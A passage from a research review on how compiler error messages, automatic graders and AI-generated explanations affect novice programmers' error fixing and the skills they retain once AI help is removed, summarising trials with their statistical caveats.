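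Results on smaller tasks were more mixed. In a 2012 experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues, 27 people used an unfamiliar, undocumented code library, and static types made them faster on some tasks and slower on others. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (2014) found that static types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors, but did not help with semantic errors, where the program breaks no type rule but still does the wrong thing. The version of the age program that prints 411 has a semantic error.

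People who worked without static types also moved between files more often, perhaps to look for information that type names would have given them. The benefit of static types might come from the names rather than the checking. Samuel Spiza and Hanenberg tested this in 2014 by giving 20 people type names in a language that did not check them. The names alone made people faster, but a single wrong name made them slower than having none. A type checker rejects code that contradicts its type names, so some of its value comes from keeping wrong names out of the code that programmers read.

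These experiments were small and mostly measured time. They don't show whether people who work with a type checker become better at reasoning about types without one.

### The style of Rust and Elm

The designers of two newer languages, Elm and Rust, treated error messages as a central part of the product. *Better Java Compiler Error Messages* (2023), a blog post, gives an example from Elm, a language for web pages. When a programmer asks for an `h7` heading, which does not exist, the compiler prints "I cannot find a `Html.h7` variable", shows the line, lists similar existing names, such as `h1` and `h2`, and links to a page about imports. The post attributes the quality of these messages partly to Elm's small size, which left its designer time to work on them.

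Rust's compiler rejects many programs that other compilers accept, because it also checks that they use memory safely. Newcomers therefore see a lot of errors. In 2016 its developers redesigned the messages around the programmer's own code:

```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
 --> src/main.rs:2:20
  |
2 |     let age: i32 = "41";
  |              ---   ^^^^ expected `i32`, found `&str`
  |              |
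  |              expected due to this
```

The carets mark the text "41" and the dashes mark the declaration that `age` is a whole number (`i32`), so the message shows both sides of the conflict. This fits Kohn's view of errors as inconsistencies. A programmer who wants more detail can look up the error code, E0308, for a long explanation with examples, while an expert can ignore it.

Research with professionals supports giving the reason for an error. Barik, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *How Should Compilers Explain Problems to Developers?*, asked 68 professional developers to compare pairs of messages. The developers preferred the message with a properly structured argument when neither offered a fix, but accepted a poorer argument if it came with a fix.

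That preference can mislead people. In the `sublist` task, the code editor Eclipse suggested removing the `@Override` annotation, which cleared the error but was the wrong repair. A rule-based tool can suggest a bad fix as consistently as it reports an error. Its suggestions are safest when there are few choices and programmers can easily tell them apart, as in Elm's list of headings.

The Elm compiler's use of "I" in its messages is also a social cue, so a compiler can use social cues and still give the same output every time. The effect of such cues is uncertain. Prather and colleagues mention an experiment by Michael Lee and Amy Ko with Gidget, a game that teaches programming. Players whose game character was more personified and took the blame for errors completed more levels than players with a less personified version, in a similar amount of time. No comparable experiment has separated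 the effect of Elm's first-person wording from that of its lists and hints.

### Trial and error against automatic graders

Many courses use an automatic grader, which compiles each submission and runs it on test cases. Students can keep resubmitting until the tests pass, for example by changing `<` to `<=` and back, without finding out why the code works. In Denny and colleagues' trial, the students who saw standard messages made about 135 submissions each for ten short exercises. About 80 did not compile, and 45 compiled but failed a test. Some were surely guesses, but these students also used the grader as their compiler, and programmers normally compile often.

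In a clearer case of misuse, Pettit and colleagues saw some students resubmit, unchanged, a program they knew would not compile, apparently hoping for a different result. The researchers point out that such persistence often works with people. Resubmitting could not help here because the tool checking the code gives the same result for the same input.

Teachers have tried several ways to discourage guessing. Marmoset, a grader from the University of Maryland, gave students three tokens for running the instructor's hidden tests, and each used token was replaced after 24 hours. Elisa Baniassad and colleagues at the University of British Columbia penalized any submission that scored lower than the one before, which gave students a reason to test their code before submitting it. Stephen Edwards of Virginia Tech proposed in 2004 that students write their own tests and be graded on how thorough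 the tests were. Students who write a test have to work out in advance what the program should do, a step they skip when they guess.

A limit automatically reduces the number of submissions, so a lower count isn't evidence that students think more between attempts. Randomly assigning the limit and later testing both groups without the grader would give better evidence. Limits also affect students who aren't guessing. The student who spent two hours on the odd-sum exercise was removing real errors one by one, and a cap of ten submissions would have cut off the only feedback available.

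## Do AI explanations help novices fix errors?

Experts who rewrite compiler messages by hand can cover only the errors they expect. A language model can explain any error within seconds, using the student's own variable names, so several universities have added one to a compiler or an automatic grader. Students who get AI explanations usually need fewer attempts to fix a program, but they don't always finish sooner, and most students fix the program with or without the explanation. These results all concern supported performance, so they don't show what students can do once the explanations are gone.

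### Fewer attempts, but not always less time

Sierra Wang, John Mitchell and Chris Piech of Stanford University ran the largest trial, with 8,762 students in an online course, and reported it in *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*. Students saw either standard error messages, messages enhanced in one of several older ways, messages based on the course's discussion forum, or messages that a GPT model wrote on the spot. Students with GPT messages repeated an error on the next attempt 23.1% less often than students with standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it. No other type of message helped as much, and the benefit did not differ significantly between students from different social backgrounds. The conference programme lists slightly larger reductions, 23.5% and 36.1%, for over 9,000 students.

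The 23% reduction is relative to how often students repeat errors after standard messages, so the absolute reduction is smaller. In Pettit and colleagues' C++ course, students repeated an error after about 14% of standard messages. If the same rate applied in the online course, GPT messages would have lowered it to about 11%, or about three fewer repeats per hundred messages.

Santos and Becker got a less encouraging result in the same year. Their 106 students each tried to fix six faulty C programs. For each program, the student saw one of three messages, chosen at random: the standard message from GCC, a widely used C compiler, an explanation by GPT-4, or a brief message by an expert. Students fixed 98% of the programs, so the messages could affect little except speed. Compared with GCC's messages, GPT-4's explanations made students significantly faster on one program and significantly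 slower on another, which had a missing parameter. The expert's messages did best, although they suggested the same fixes as GPT-4's. Students worked significantly faster with them than with GPT-4's on four of the six programs according to the paper's results table, or five according to its conclusion. On one program, the medians differed by 39 seconds.

The two trials' results are compatible because one measured how many attempts students needed to fix an error, while the other measured how long they took. A student who spends a minute reading a long explanation and then fixes the program on the first try has used fewer attempts but may not have saved any time. Which matters more depends on the course, and saving attempts may matter more if the grader limits submissions.

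The Stanford trial was also large enough to detect small effects. In Santos and Becker's trial, only about 35 students saw each kind of message on each program, so a moderate difference between GPT-4 and GCC could easily have gone undetected. The expert's advantage is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared on four programs. It suggests a correct explanation can still slow the reader down. Length is the most obvious possible cause, but the expert may also have chosen clearer words or put the important point first.

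Models have improved a lot since 2024, so neither trial is good evidence of how well a current model explains errors. Santos and Becker's comparison with an expert is less outdated, because it concerns how quickly people can use a correct explanation.

### How often the explanations are right

In *dcc --help*, Taylor, Renzella and colleagues (2023) checked the content of the AI explanations. They added a language model, GPT-3.5, to DCC, a compiler that the University of New South Wales in Sydney uses to teach C. DCC already had simple, hand-written explanations for common errors. A student who still doesn't understand an error can type `dcc --help`, and the compiler sends the model the program, the compiler's error message and the line number. If the error occurred while the program was running, the compiler also sends the values of the variables at that moment.

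One of their examples fills an array, which is a numbered row of values, and prints the value at position 0:

```c
int numbers[10];
for (int i = 1; i < 10; i++) {
    numbers[i] = i;
}
printf("%d\n", numbers[0]);
```

C numbers array positions from 0, but the loop starts at 1, so position 0 never gets a value. GCC compiled the program without any message, and the program happened to print 0. DCC stopped at the last line and reported an uninitialized variable. The model correctly explained that `numbers[0]` had no value and suggested adding `numbers[0] = 0;` before the last line. This clears the error but doesn't change the loop, so a student who meant the loop to fill all ten positions may not notice that it starts in the wrong place. The model also gave the line of code to add, although the developers had twice instructed it not to give code.

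Over ten weeks, students in courses with 2,565 people requested more than 64,000 explanations. Four reviewers with teaching experience assessed a random sample of 400. Half explained errors that the compiler caught before the program ran, and half explained errors that appeared while it was running.

| Reviewers' judgement | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | 90% | 75% |
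| No inaccuracies | 78% | 53% |
| Guidance would solve the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Complete | 72% | 39% |
| Included a solution in code | 48% | 49% |

Taylor and colleagues think run-time errors are harder to explain because the model has to account for the program's state. The compiler's message about a missing bracket already contains most of what an explanation needs, whereas a bad value may have come from a line far from the one that failed. The explanations were therefore least reliable for run-time errors, where the compiler helps students least. The reviewers agreed only moderately on most of their judgements, and the researchers did not measure whether the explanations helped students fix their errors.

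GPT-3.5 is now very old, and developers have worked on its faults. Ross, Kansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model for teaching and built it into DCC, as they describe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education*. *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Models as a Viable Alternative to Proprietary LLMs* (2026) reports similar training for smaller models, using 40,000 examples based on beginners' C errors. This was done partly because large models tend to help too much.

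A better model can still be wrong about a course whose material is newer than its training data. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) gave students hints from GPT-4o in an online web development course at Aalto University in Finland. Few students rated the hints as good or poor, but 31 of the 45 ratings were "poor", and the researchers read those hints to find out why. Twelve suggested fixes for an older version of a technology that the course taught. Another twelve reported a fault in code that followed the course's own examples. Seven identified no fault in a program that had failed its tests. Three of these hints were correct, and the students had used them in their final solutions.

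Students rated too few hints to show how common each fault was. The ratings still suggest that including the course materials in the request to the model could help. A compiler rarely has this problem, because students usually run the same version that the course teaches.

### Hints and failing test cases

A model can also write feedback that a computer can check, such as a test case. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) compared explanations with failing test cases in a Python course in autumn 2025. After every submission, the 215 students learned whether their program passed the instructor's tests. If it failed, some also got a short hint in words, some got a new test case meant to make the program fail, and some got nothing more. GPT-4o mini, a small model chosen for its low cost, wrote both kinds of feedback from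 the exercise and the student's code.

The odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.3 times higher for students who got hints than for students who got only the test verdicts. Heickal and Lan describe the students with hints as "more than twice as likely" to succeed, but 2.3 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 90 of 100 students succeed without hints, the odds are 9 to 1, and 2.3 times that is about 21 to 1, or 95 students in 100. At any given attempt, students with hints were about 9% more likely to reach a correct solution. Test cases made no clear difference to eventual success, and students who got them may have needed slightly more attempts.

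The immediate effects were tiny. After a hint, 34.5% of next submissions passed more tests than the one before, compared with 32.7% after a test case and 31.4% after the verdicts alone. Chance could easily explain these differences.

Heickal and Lan assigned the kinds of feedback at random, but they call their results associations because students got AI feedback only when a submission failed. A student who failed six times had six chances to get some. The feedback students received therefore depended partly on how well they were doing, so the groups may not have been equally able. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Struggling students collect more feedback, which makes it look less useful than it is. Persistent students also collect more, and they may succeed because they keep trying, which would make the feedback look more useful than it is. A fairer test would assign one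 kind of feedback to each student before the first attempt and then compare everyone in each group, including those who never needed it.

Many of the test cases were also wrong. Heickal and Lan ran each one on the student's program and on a correct solution. They found that 66% were valid, with the student's program failing and the correct solution passing. The correct solution failed another 24%, usually a sign that the model had given the wrong expected output. The remaining 10% revealed no fault. A student who trusts a wrong expected output may break working code.

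The grader could run the same check before showing a test case to the student, and discard the third that are no use. This works in any course where the teacher has written a solution. No similar check exists for hints. Heickal and Lan used another model, GPT-4.1, to assess 442 hints, and it labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. The test cases had to pass an exact check, while the hints only had to be labelled helpful by a model from the same company as the one that wrote them, so these results do not show that hints are more accurate than test cases.

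Even valid test cases did not reduce the number of further submissions students made, though students who got them passed more of the instructor's tests. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the skill to use a counterexample. To use one, a student has to follow the input through the program, find where a value first goes wrong and work out which line is responsible. A hint in words may spare them most of these steps. If Heickal and Lan are right, beginners may benefit more from feedback they can understand than from feedback they can easily check. They recommend giving beginners the test case together with an explanation.

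### Does length matter?

In the Aalto course, Mihaylova and colleagues compared three formats of AI feedback with the usual error logs alone. Each student got a randomly chosen format for each assignment. The researchers analysed 3,153 cases in which a student solved an assignment within 30 minutes.

| Format | Content | Change in solving time | Change in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | −11% | −16% |
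| Single-issue | One problem, with a fix and a reason | −19% | −9% |
| Diagnostic | Up to three problems, with no fixes | −18% | −18% |

All three formats helped, and the two with less guidance saved slightly more time. The diagnostic format is the closest to a compiler message. The researchers told the model to state what was wrong, where, and with what effect, and to leave out praise, filler and instructions. Students solved assignments about as fast with this format as with the single-issue format, in which the researchers asked the model for a kind tone and a fix. This suggests that feedback from a language model can be useful without sounding like a conversation. It doesn't show that tone has no effect, because the two formats differ in several ways.

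These results leave out students who were stuck for more than 30 minutes, who may have needed help the most. The feedback seemed to benefit students with over three years of programming experience more than beginners, though that difference was uncertain.

The study did not measure message length, but *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) did, in the same kind of course. Students received feedback from three successive models, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5. The paper analysed 4,437 messages that students received after a wrong first attempt. For every additional 205 characters, or roughly 35 words, the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half. Students also needed about 21% more attempts to reach a solution and took about 25% longer to submit again.

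These figures don't show that shorter messages would help. Nobody assigned message length at random, and a program with more faults tends to get a longer message. Suppose one student's program has a single misspelled name and another's has three separate faults. The second student gets more text and is more likely to fail the next attempt, even if the whole message is useful. Cutting that message to one fault might make failure even more likely. The analysis allowed for each student's ability and each exercise's difficulty, but not for the number of faults in each program. Part of the extra time may also come from the model, which takes longer to write a longer message.

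A direct test would randomly assign students to see either a full or a shortened version of the same message. Mihaylova and colleagues call for such experiments. Santos and Becker's trial comes closest so far because the expert and GPT-4 suggested the same fixes, but their messages differed in writer as well as length.

When messages were equally long and easy to read, students with the diagnostic format needed fewer further attempts than those with the single-issue format. With the two older models, they also took longer to resubmit. The same trade-off between attempts and time appears in the 2024 trials. Perhaps students who aren't given a fix have to think for longer and then make a better repair.

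Newer models did not steadily improve on the grader's ordinary feedback. With o3-mini, students who got AI feedback solved exercises faster and in fewer attempts. With GPT-5 mini, they still needed fewer attempts, but those who got the diagnostic format took longer than students without AI feedback. With GPT-5.5, students who got single-issue feedback were faster, but the other comparisons of solving speed and attempts were too uncertain to interpret. No model clearly affected whether students eventually solved an exercise.

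These changes may come from differences between the students rather than between the models. Different students took the course in each period, and from January 2026 they got AI feedback only if they opted in. Students who find the course hard have more reason to opt in. Students who later received feedback typically needed 1.5 attempts on the parts of the final project that they began before their first AI message, while those who never received any needed one. Some of the apparent slowness with GPT-5 mini may therefore come from who chose to use it.

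### When the explanation appears

In the second Aalto study, students resubmitted within a minute about half of the time after a wrong first attempt. In many of these cases, the student had probably spotted a small slip and did not need an explanation. Explaining every error automatically gives such students extra text to read or skip, while explaining errors only on request depends on students being willing to ask.

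Students in Prather and colleagues' study didn't want to press a button marked "Need More Help?", but `dcc --help` was popular. Taylor and colleagues report that 93% of the students used it at least once, and that 47% of requests came between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when few teachers were available. Several design features may have helped make it popular. The compiler's own message comes first, and a line below it offers an AI explanation to anyone who doesn't understand. The explanation appears in the same window, with a warning that it may be wrong. Students who request many explanations in a short time get a reminder to use the tool sparingly.

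In *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI*, Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues (2024) added GPT-4 to the grader at Abilene Christian University in Texas, so that students automatically received a hint with each submission. They tried this on one extra-credit exercise about finding the prime factors of a number. The 42 students averaged 6.4 submissions each, significantly more than in any of the previous ten years, although the researchers had expected the hints to reduce the number of submissions.

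Vague hints are one likely cause. Eight of the nine students who answered a follow-up survey complained that hints were vague, including one who was told to check the loop in a program that had two loops. The model's instructions prohibited it from giving answers or code, and the request included the student's program but not the exercise or the test the program had failed. One hint that the researchers reproduce was written for a teacher and advised them to "ask the student" to review the output.

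The rise in submissions may also have a harmless cause, since students could get another hint only by submitting again. Some students in Pettit and colleagues' study had submitted programs specifically to see an enhanced message. The comparison with earlier years is weak anyway, because by 2023 students could get help from ChatGPT outside the grader.

### What students like and what works

Students can value AI feedback even when they don't think it saves them time. In the Texas study, 26 of 33 students said the exercise had not taken less time than usual, but 23 wanted AI help with other assignments. Most thought they had learned about as much as usual or more, though Kimmel and colleagues did not test this.

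Santos, Salmon and Hammer (2025) provide clearer evidence that students may not fix errors fastest with the explanations they prefer. They gave students explanations from GPT-4o and from a version of it that had been trained further. Mihaylova and colleagues report that the students preferred ordinary GPT-4o but fixed errors faster with the other version. Moraru and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation can feel better without making its reader better at debugging.

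Students sometimes prefer the messages that help them fix errors fastest. In Santos and Becker's trial, the expert's messages got both the best ratings and the best repair times. But students who see only one version of an explanation may misjudge how much it helps, because they can't tell how long the same repair would have taken with another. Their preferences may also reflect benefits other than speed, such as feeling less discouraged or understanding the error, and a faster repair is weak evidence of that understanding. A course survey is therefore weak evidence about which messages get errors fixed.

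Most of this research also leaves out the chance to reply, which is what makes conversational feedback different. Being able to reply would have let the student with two loops ask which one the hint meant, and one of the Texas students complained that there was "no way to converse with it". Follow-up questions might clarify a vague hint. They might also allow shorter messages, because students could ask for more detail when they needed it.

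Bassner, Lottner and Krusche (2025) compared chat systems in a randomized trial, which Mihaylova and colleagues summarize. Students worked with an AI tutor that could see the context of their work, with a general-purpose chatbot, or without AI. The three groups did not differ significantly in completion time, code correctness or learning, but with only 33 students in total, the trial could have missed even a large effect.

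## What skill is left when the AI help is taken away?

People who practise with AI help usually lose most of their advantage once the help is gone, and in several trials they did worse than people who had never had it. The main exceptions are some tutoring systems designed to teach and one trial in which students used an ordinary chatbot to study a new topic. In the programming trials, both groups had the usual compiler or interpreter messages while they practised, so these trials compare deterministic tool feedback alone with the same feedback plus AI.

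### When the explanations stop

*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied 257 students in a first-semester C# course. A grading platform compiled and tested every program they submitted. Half of the students, chosen at random, also got an explanation from GPT-4 when a program did not compile. For a missing semicolon, the explanation covered what the compiler's message meant, where to add the semicolon, and the general rule. These students got explanations only in the first half of each of the 14 modules. In the second half, everyone had only the compiler's messages and the test results.

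While the explanations were available, they raised students' final scores by an estimated 2.9 points out of 100. Students were also less likely to spend an unusually long time on a task, or to submit seven or more times without solving it, which the researchers call wheel spinning. Both benefits disappeared when the explanations stopped. It is unclear whether the score gain lasted, because the estimate fell to 1.6 points, with a margin of error that includes both zero and the original gain. The only significant benefit after removal was on hard tasks, where fewer students took unusually long. Zhou and colleagues made 16 comparisons at that stage, so chance could easily produce one such result.

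The explanations did no measurable lasting harm either. Students had few chances to learn from them, because fewer than 10% of submissions failed to compile. That figure comes from Maciej Pankiewicz and Ryan Baker's 2024 paper on GPT hints in an introductory course. Both researchers also worked on the explanations study, and the two papers may cover some of the same students, so they may not be independent evidence.

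An earlier trial by the same pair had a more hopeful result. Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, offered GPT-3.5 hints to half of 132 second-semester students in Warsaw. The hints covered failed tests and run-time errors as well as compiler errors, and were available on 38 of 46 tasks. On the other eight, which were slightly harder, students who had practised with hints needed about six minutes less per task than the control group. But they were less likely to be right in their first six attempts, and caught up only at the seventh.

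Both results can be true if students who were used to hints submitted sooner and checked their work less. A student who expects a comment on every failed program has little reason to test it first. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 50 students attempted the eight tasks. They did so voluntarily, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The 2023 and 2025 trials probably involved different students. The Warsaw group was in its second semester in spring 2023, while Zhou and colleagues' first-semester students used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released that June. Pankiewicz and Baker measured how long students took to solve a task, while Zhou and colleagues measured the time between a student's first and last submissions. In Zhou and colleagues' larger trial, after the explanations stopped, students who had received them took about 43 seconds longer by this measure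 than the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't support the idea that AI hints make students faster later on.

The Warsaw trial also recorded how often students opened the details of a failed test after a wrong submission. On tasks with hints, the typical student in the hint group did so 32% of the time, compared with 71% in the control group. On tasks without hints, the figures were 77% and 67%. The hints had partly replaced the test results, but students went back to the test results when hints were unavailable.

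### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied more experienced people. More than half of their 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks with written instructions, and could search the web and run their code as often as they liked. Half could also ask a chat assistant, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

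In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of control participants used AI against instructions. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Average quiz scores were 50% with AI and 67% without, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship that supported Shen. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the gap was probably slightly smaller than the 17 percentage points in Anthropic's figures. The effect size (d) was 0.738, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, yet their group still scored higher on the quiz questions about that task.

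The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this is weaker evidence than the overall gap. They suggest that the gap was largest here because people without AI had more practice with errors. The median participant without AI encountered three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI.

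Some of those errors were typing slips and had little to do with Trio. Others required an understanding of how the library works. One of the tasks was to write a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. Here is a version with a typical mistake:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

Calling an ordinary Python function runs it. Calling a function defined with `async`, as `trio.sleep` is, only creates a coroutine, an object that represents work still to do. Python does the work when the program awaits the coroutine, and Trio can run other functions during the wait. The second line should therefore be `await trio.sleep(2.1)`. Without the `await`, the greeting appears at once and Python adds a warning:

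```
RuntimeWarning: coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited
```

The programmer now has a program that doesn't pause and a message identifying the step that never ran. The fix is to add one word, `await`, but to understand why it works, the programmer has to learn that calling `trio.sleep` did not run it. The quiz tested this idea. Someone who pastes in a correct solution also gets the `await` but has no particular reason to notice it. Believing that calling an async function runs it also causes another common error, in which the programmer passes Trio the coroutine `delayed_hello()` where it expects the function `delayed_hello`.

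This account is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Shen and Tamkin did not randomly assign people to encounter errors, and Anthropic calls the link between errors and learning a hypothesis. People without AI also spent more time actively writing code. The number of errors may therefore partly reflect how much of the program a person wrote, and writing it may have taught them something.

The researchers also sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

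| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
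| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the control group. They ran into many errors and fixed them without the AI. With groups this small, one unusual person can change an average a lot. People also chose how to use the assistant, and those who were more curious or skilled may have asked better questions.

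Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill from coding agents, which can write a program with even less input from the person. With a chat assistant, people at least have to work out what to ask. Some participants spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions as they wrote it.

### Two days later

Shen and Tamkin's quiz came right after the tasks, so it could not measure how long the difference lasted. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people again after 48 hours. They analysed results from 55 computer science students in Sydney who wrote three short C functions with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, and the web search group scored 69%. On ten questions about the work, answered without access to their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%.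 Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group had therefore taken in less during the tasks rather than forgotten faster afterwards.

The questions tested memory more than skill. Some covered general programming concepts, and others covered details of the student's own solution. For one question, students had to recall a line of their code. Right after the session, 85% of the web-search group recalled it accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Many students with ChatGPT had not written the line themselves. They credited themselves with 45% of their submitted code, compared with 81% in the web-search group. They also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the web-search group, so some of the gap may come from the shorter time.

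Other programming research has found less harm. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment with Python beginners in which AI help improved coding scores but made no significant difference to retention, immediately or a week later. They also cite a meta-analysis in which students with AI finished faster and scored higher on their tasks but showed no significant advantage in learning.

### Giving up sooner

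People may do worse without AI because they know less or because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured both in three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Two used fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, and one used reading comprehension. Participants practised with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given the correct answers to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". Then, without warning, the researchers removed the model and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and a skip counted as a wrong answer.

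| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved without help (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3: reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

All the differences were significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. Extra skips can explain only about half of each gap in problems solved, even if everyone who skipped would otherwise have answered correctly. The rest came from wrong answers.

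The first experiment had a serious flaw in how it screened people. To remove those who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the AI group probably kept more people with weak skills. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. They excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap in problems solved was 6 points instead of 17. The second experiment is therefore the better guide to the effect on fractions, which it found to be small (d = 0.20).

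In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The groups had done about equally well on three easy pretest problems, before they had AI. But the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. This suggests that the groups differed in ways the pretest did not reveal. Some of the gap between participants who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may therefore come from differences that existed before they used the AI.

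The setting may also have encouraged people to give up, because pay did not depend on correct answers and they had just lost a helpful tool. In the last two experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar before the test, but it had contained only worked examples or reading tips. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterward, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people who use AI every day become less persistent.

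### Tutors and ordinary chatbots

The best-known trial of AI help with schoolwork, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), tested two versions of GPT-4 in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. One was a plain chatbot, and the other was a tutor that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, among roughly 1,000 students, the plain version raised performance during practice by 48%, but the students who used it then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam taken without it. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), put the effects on the exam at −0.19 standard deviations for the plain version and −0.01 for the tutor. The tutor's safeguards thus prevented the harm but, as *On-Premises Multi-Course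 RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, did not improve what students could do unaided.

Other AI tutors have produced gains. Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one in a university physics course with a crossover design, in which each student tries both forms of teaching at different times. Students did better on immediate tests after using the AI tutor than after class sessions built around active exercises. That comparison does not show how they would have done working alone with a textbook and an answer key. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, in five British secondary schools, with human tutors supervising. LearnLM helped during the sessions, but the researchers write that measuring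 longer-term effects would require giving each student the same support for months and then using an outside test.

Chatbots can also help students learn without being specially designed as tutors. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary chatbots. Immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their unaided essays higher.

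About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, most often to have it explain concepts. They spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching for information. Students who mainly had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so their results are very uncertain.

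This trial tested knowledge of a topic, while Shen and Tamkin tested people on code they had just learned to write. A good explanation of gene editing contains much of what someone needs for a test on it. An explanation of `await` may help too, but finding a missing `await` in a program also takes practice.

### What causes the loss?

Conversation itself is unlikely to cause the harm. Bastani and colleagues' tutor was also a chat system, and it did no measurable harm. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with ordinary chatbots. The Warsaw students could not reply to their hints, but they started badly on the tasks without hints.

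Giving students answers explains the results better. Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they randomly assigned which students got the version that gave solutions. However, the tutor version also drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, so better hints may have offset some of the harm. A small answer may also do less harm than a complete one. Zhou and colleagues' students were told exactly where to put a missing semicolon and showed no measurable harm later, perhaps because they had written the rest of the program themselves. We don't yet know how large an answer can be before it does harm, which is one form of Koedinger and Aleven's assistance dilemma.

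Someone who pastes in working code rarely sees an error message, so the effect of seeing fewer errors is hard to separate from the effect of being given answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants who got a fraction problem wrong immediately saw the correct solution, so people who copied right answers from the AI got less of this feedback as well as less practice. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group of four who repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code scored lowest, while those who asked about concepts and fixed their own errors did well. This suggests that people learn by resolving errors and that seeing them is not enough, but it could also mean that people who were already lost asked for the most repairs.

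If resolving errors does teach people, an interpreter's terse warning has an advantage its designers may not have intended, because it leaves the programmer to fix the error. But a beginner who can't find a fix, like the student who submitted 31 programs without getting one to compile, doesn't benefit.

People's goals may matter as well. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish the tasks as fast as possible, though the participants knew that a quiz would follow. Someone who wants to finish will ask for the code, while someone who expects to need the knowledge may ask for an explanation. Time matters for a similar reason. In Contractor and Reyes's study, both groups spent the same time learning on average, while Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users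 finished early and stopped.

A trial could separate these causes by varying what the assistant does. One group would get finished code, another would get code with a known fault to repair, and a third would get explanations only after their own code produced an error. A control group would have only the interpreter. All groups would work for the same amount of time. Weeks later, everyone would be tested on debugging an unfamiliar program, with the same reward for doing well.

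## What do students learn from a proof assistant?

In the programming trials, everyone had a compiler or an interpreter, so the results can't show what such feedback teaches by itself. Studies of proof assistants come closer, because several compare students who practised with the software to students who practised on paper. They focus mainly on transfer, meaning whether students can write a good proof on paper without the software. Students who use a proof assistant tend to write more explicit proofs on paper. Whether they can prove more is less certain, partly because no study assigned students to the software at random. In one course, students seem to have learned too little until the designers made the software do less for them.

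### A three-line proof

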